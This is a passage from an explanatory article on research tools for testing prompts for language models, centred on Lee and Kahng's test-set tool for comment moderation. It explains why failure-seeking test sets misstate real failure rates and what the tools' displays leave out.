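Both of those tools let a user keep the cases that exposed a fault. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) makes the growing collection of such cases central to the work. Lee and Kahng first interviewed five practitioners. One said that three developers had spent one or two hours trying things out, with "roughly 100 queries in total", and that if the results looked good, they stopped testing and settled on the instructions. Another said that human review was practical only about once a month.

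The tool works in a loop. It generates inputs that the current instructions are likely to handle badly, and the user marks each output as correct or incorrect. If an output is incorrect, the user explains why, and the tool writes three similar inputs to check for the same fault. It then suggests a change to the instructions and reruns every case in the collection. A language model first judges the new outputs, and the user can overrule its verdicts.

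Sixteen university students in South Korea each wrote instructions for moderating comments, once with the full tool and once with a simpler version in which they had to invent their own tests. They had up to ten minutes each time, and both versions began with the same three examples.

| Measure | Full tool | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the test set | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Examples that exposed a failure | 51.9% (93 of 179) | 26.7% (23 of 86) |
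| Kinds of content covered, out of 24 | 13.8 (58%) | 11.7 (49%) |
| Agreement with the participant's own verdicts (F1) | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Test sets grew by almost 80% but covered only 18% more kinds of content. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the most common kinds turn up first. The tool also deliberately writes three near copies of every failure, and a participant complained that examples generated together seemed similar. Lee and Kahng acknowledge that the larger sets explain part of the gain in coverage.

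The last row is the best evidence in this group of studies that a tool led to a better result and not just to more testing. After each session, participants labelled 20 real comments that they hadn't used while writing their instructions, and the researchers checked whether a model following those instructions gave the same verdicts. F1, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of flagged comments that the participant objected to with the share of comments the participant objected to that the model flagged.

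The study can't show that the extra tests caused the improvement. Unlike the simpler version, the full tool also suggested new wording for the instructions, and that alone could have helped. Participants also labelled the comments after using the tool, so their standards may have moved towards the instructions they had just written.

### The cost of looking for failures

A test set chosen to expose failures can't be used to estimate the failure rate, and a simulation by Lee and Kahng shows how far off such an estimate can be. They replaced the human user with fixed sets of rules about which comments are acceptable and had software generate test comments in three ways.

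| How the software wrote the comments | Share that exposed a failure |
|---|---|
| Asked for typical comments | 3.1% |
| Asked for comments that would make the model fail | 49.7% |
| Lee and Kahng's method for finding hard cases | 63.5% |

The apparent failure rate rises twentyfold although the moderation method has not changed. A shop's manager who mistook 63.5% for the failure rate in use would expect about 1,270 bad answers a month instead of about 60, and would reject an assistant that might be good enough.

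Taking the 3.1% at face value would be just as risky. In another part of the simulation, the starting instructions gave the right verdict on only about 40% of the 20 real comments. The researchers had chosen eight of those to be borderline, but even if the model got all eight wrong, it must also have got about a third of the 12 clear-cut ones wrong. Part of the gap may come from the simulated rules, some of which are stricter or more lenient than most people would be. Still, the result suggests that when a language model is asked for typical comments, it can write ones that are much easier to judge than those people really post. The manager therefore needs to collect real questions rather than rely on ones a chatbot makes up.

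A collection of past failures also makes revisions look more successful than they are. A case gets into the collection because the model failed on it once, and some of those failures were bad luck. The system described earlier, which is right 80% of the time and has a ρ of 0.8, would fail again on 84% of the cases it had failed once. If the manager reran a hundred of its saved failures without changing a word, about 16 would seem to have been fixed.

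As with prompt-hacking, a perfect score on the cases used to develop the instructions is weak evidence that the instructions will work on new cases. Lee and Kahng therefore measured accuracy on the real comments. In the simulation, eight rounds of revision raised it from 41% to 59%, mostly in the first round.

If the manager knows how common each kind of question is, weighting can correct part of the distortion. Suppose 80 of 100 test questions are about disputed charges and 20 are easy. At the failure rates from the first example, 40% for disputes and 1% for easy questions, the system will fail on about 32% of the set. In the shop, disputes make up 30% of questions and easy ones 70%, and weighting the results to match brings the estimate back to 13%. This works only if the disputes in the set are typical. A tool that searches for failures will pick the most awkward disputes, and weighting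 by topic can't correct for that.

Keeping two sets is simpler. One holds every failure anyone has found, and the manager reruns it after each change to check whether an old fault has come back. The other holds questions drawn at random from the email folder, and only its results count towards the decision to switch the assistant on.

Researchers who study test generators tend to reward the first kind of set. In *PromptPex*, Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025) built a tool that extracts the rules in a prompt and writes tests for each one. They ran it on 22 prompts with four models and counted it as more successful than a rival generator because its tests caused more outputs that broke the rules, which is a reasonable measure for finding faults. The tool checks whether an output obeys the prompt, not whether it is correct. If a prompt told a model to reply with only a word's part of speech,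 a model that called every word a noun would follow the format perfectly.

### What the screen says about the sample

All of these tools display a count or score that users could easily mistake for a measure of how much they know.

| Tool | What the user sees | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ChainForge, by Arawjo and colleagues | How many queries a click will send | How many of the inputs are really different |
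| EvalGen, by Shankar and colleagues | How well the checks agree with the user's grades | How uncertain that agreement is after a few grades |
| AdaTest++, by Rastogi and colleagues | Saved passes and failures for each topic | Tests that the user ran but didn't save |
| Botender, by Kuo and colleagues | How many saved cases most voters call good or bad | How common such cases are in real conversations |
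| The test-set tool, by Lee and Kahng | Each version's accuracy on the current test set | That the set consists largely of hard cases |

The counts in AdaTest++ come closest to a display of sample size, since they show how thoroughly the user has explored each topic. But they include only saved tests, so if an auditor tries 20 sums, sees five mistakes, and saves those and one correct answer, the display will show five failures out of six.

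None of these displays gives a margin of error for how often the system will fail in use, or warns that there are too few examples. Arawjo's 2026 statistics package is stricter and gives no number for fewer than 15 examples, so the user can't overlook the shortage.

An interface may change behaviour more by blocking an action than by giving advice. In Bai and colleagues' experiments with faces, people stopped early despite a warning in bold type. Confidence intervals made no overall difference to people watching bar charts load. Botender doesn't let users save until they have voted on a case, but one case is very few, and Kuo and colleagues didn't test whether requiring more would lead to better decisions.

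A more informative display would separate the questions by how the manager chose them. If the system passed all ten random emails but failed four of ten about disputed charges, the display could report that the overall failure rate may still be as high as 26% and that disputed charges are a weak point. A combined score of "16 out of 20 passed" would hide both facts.

These studies don't show whether people would draw better conclusions from such a display, because they didn't measure this for their own tools. They counted tests, failures, edits and ratings. Lee and Kahng came nearest by measuring both how confident participants were that the model would behave as intended and how well it matched their verdicts on new comments. Both were higher with the full tool, but confidence was rated on a seven-point scale, which can't be compared with an F1 of 0.69. If participants had instead predicted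 how many of the 20 verdicts they would agree with, the researchers could have seen whether the larger test sets made people better at judging their own instructions or only more confident in them.
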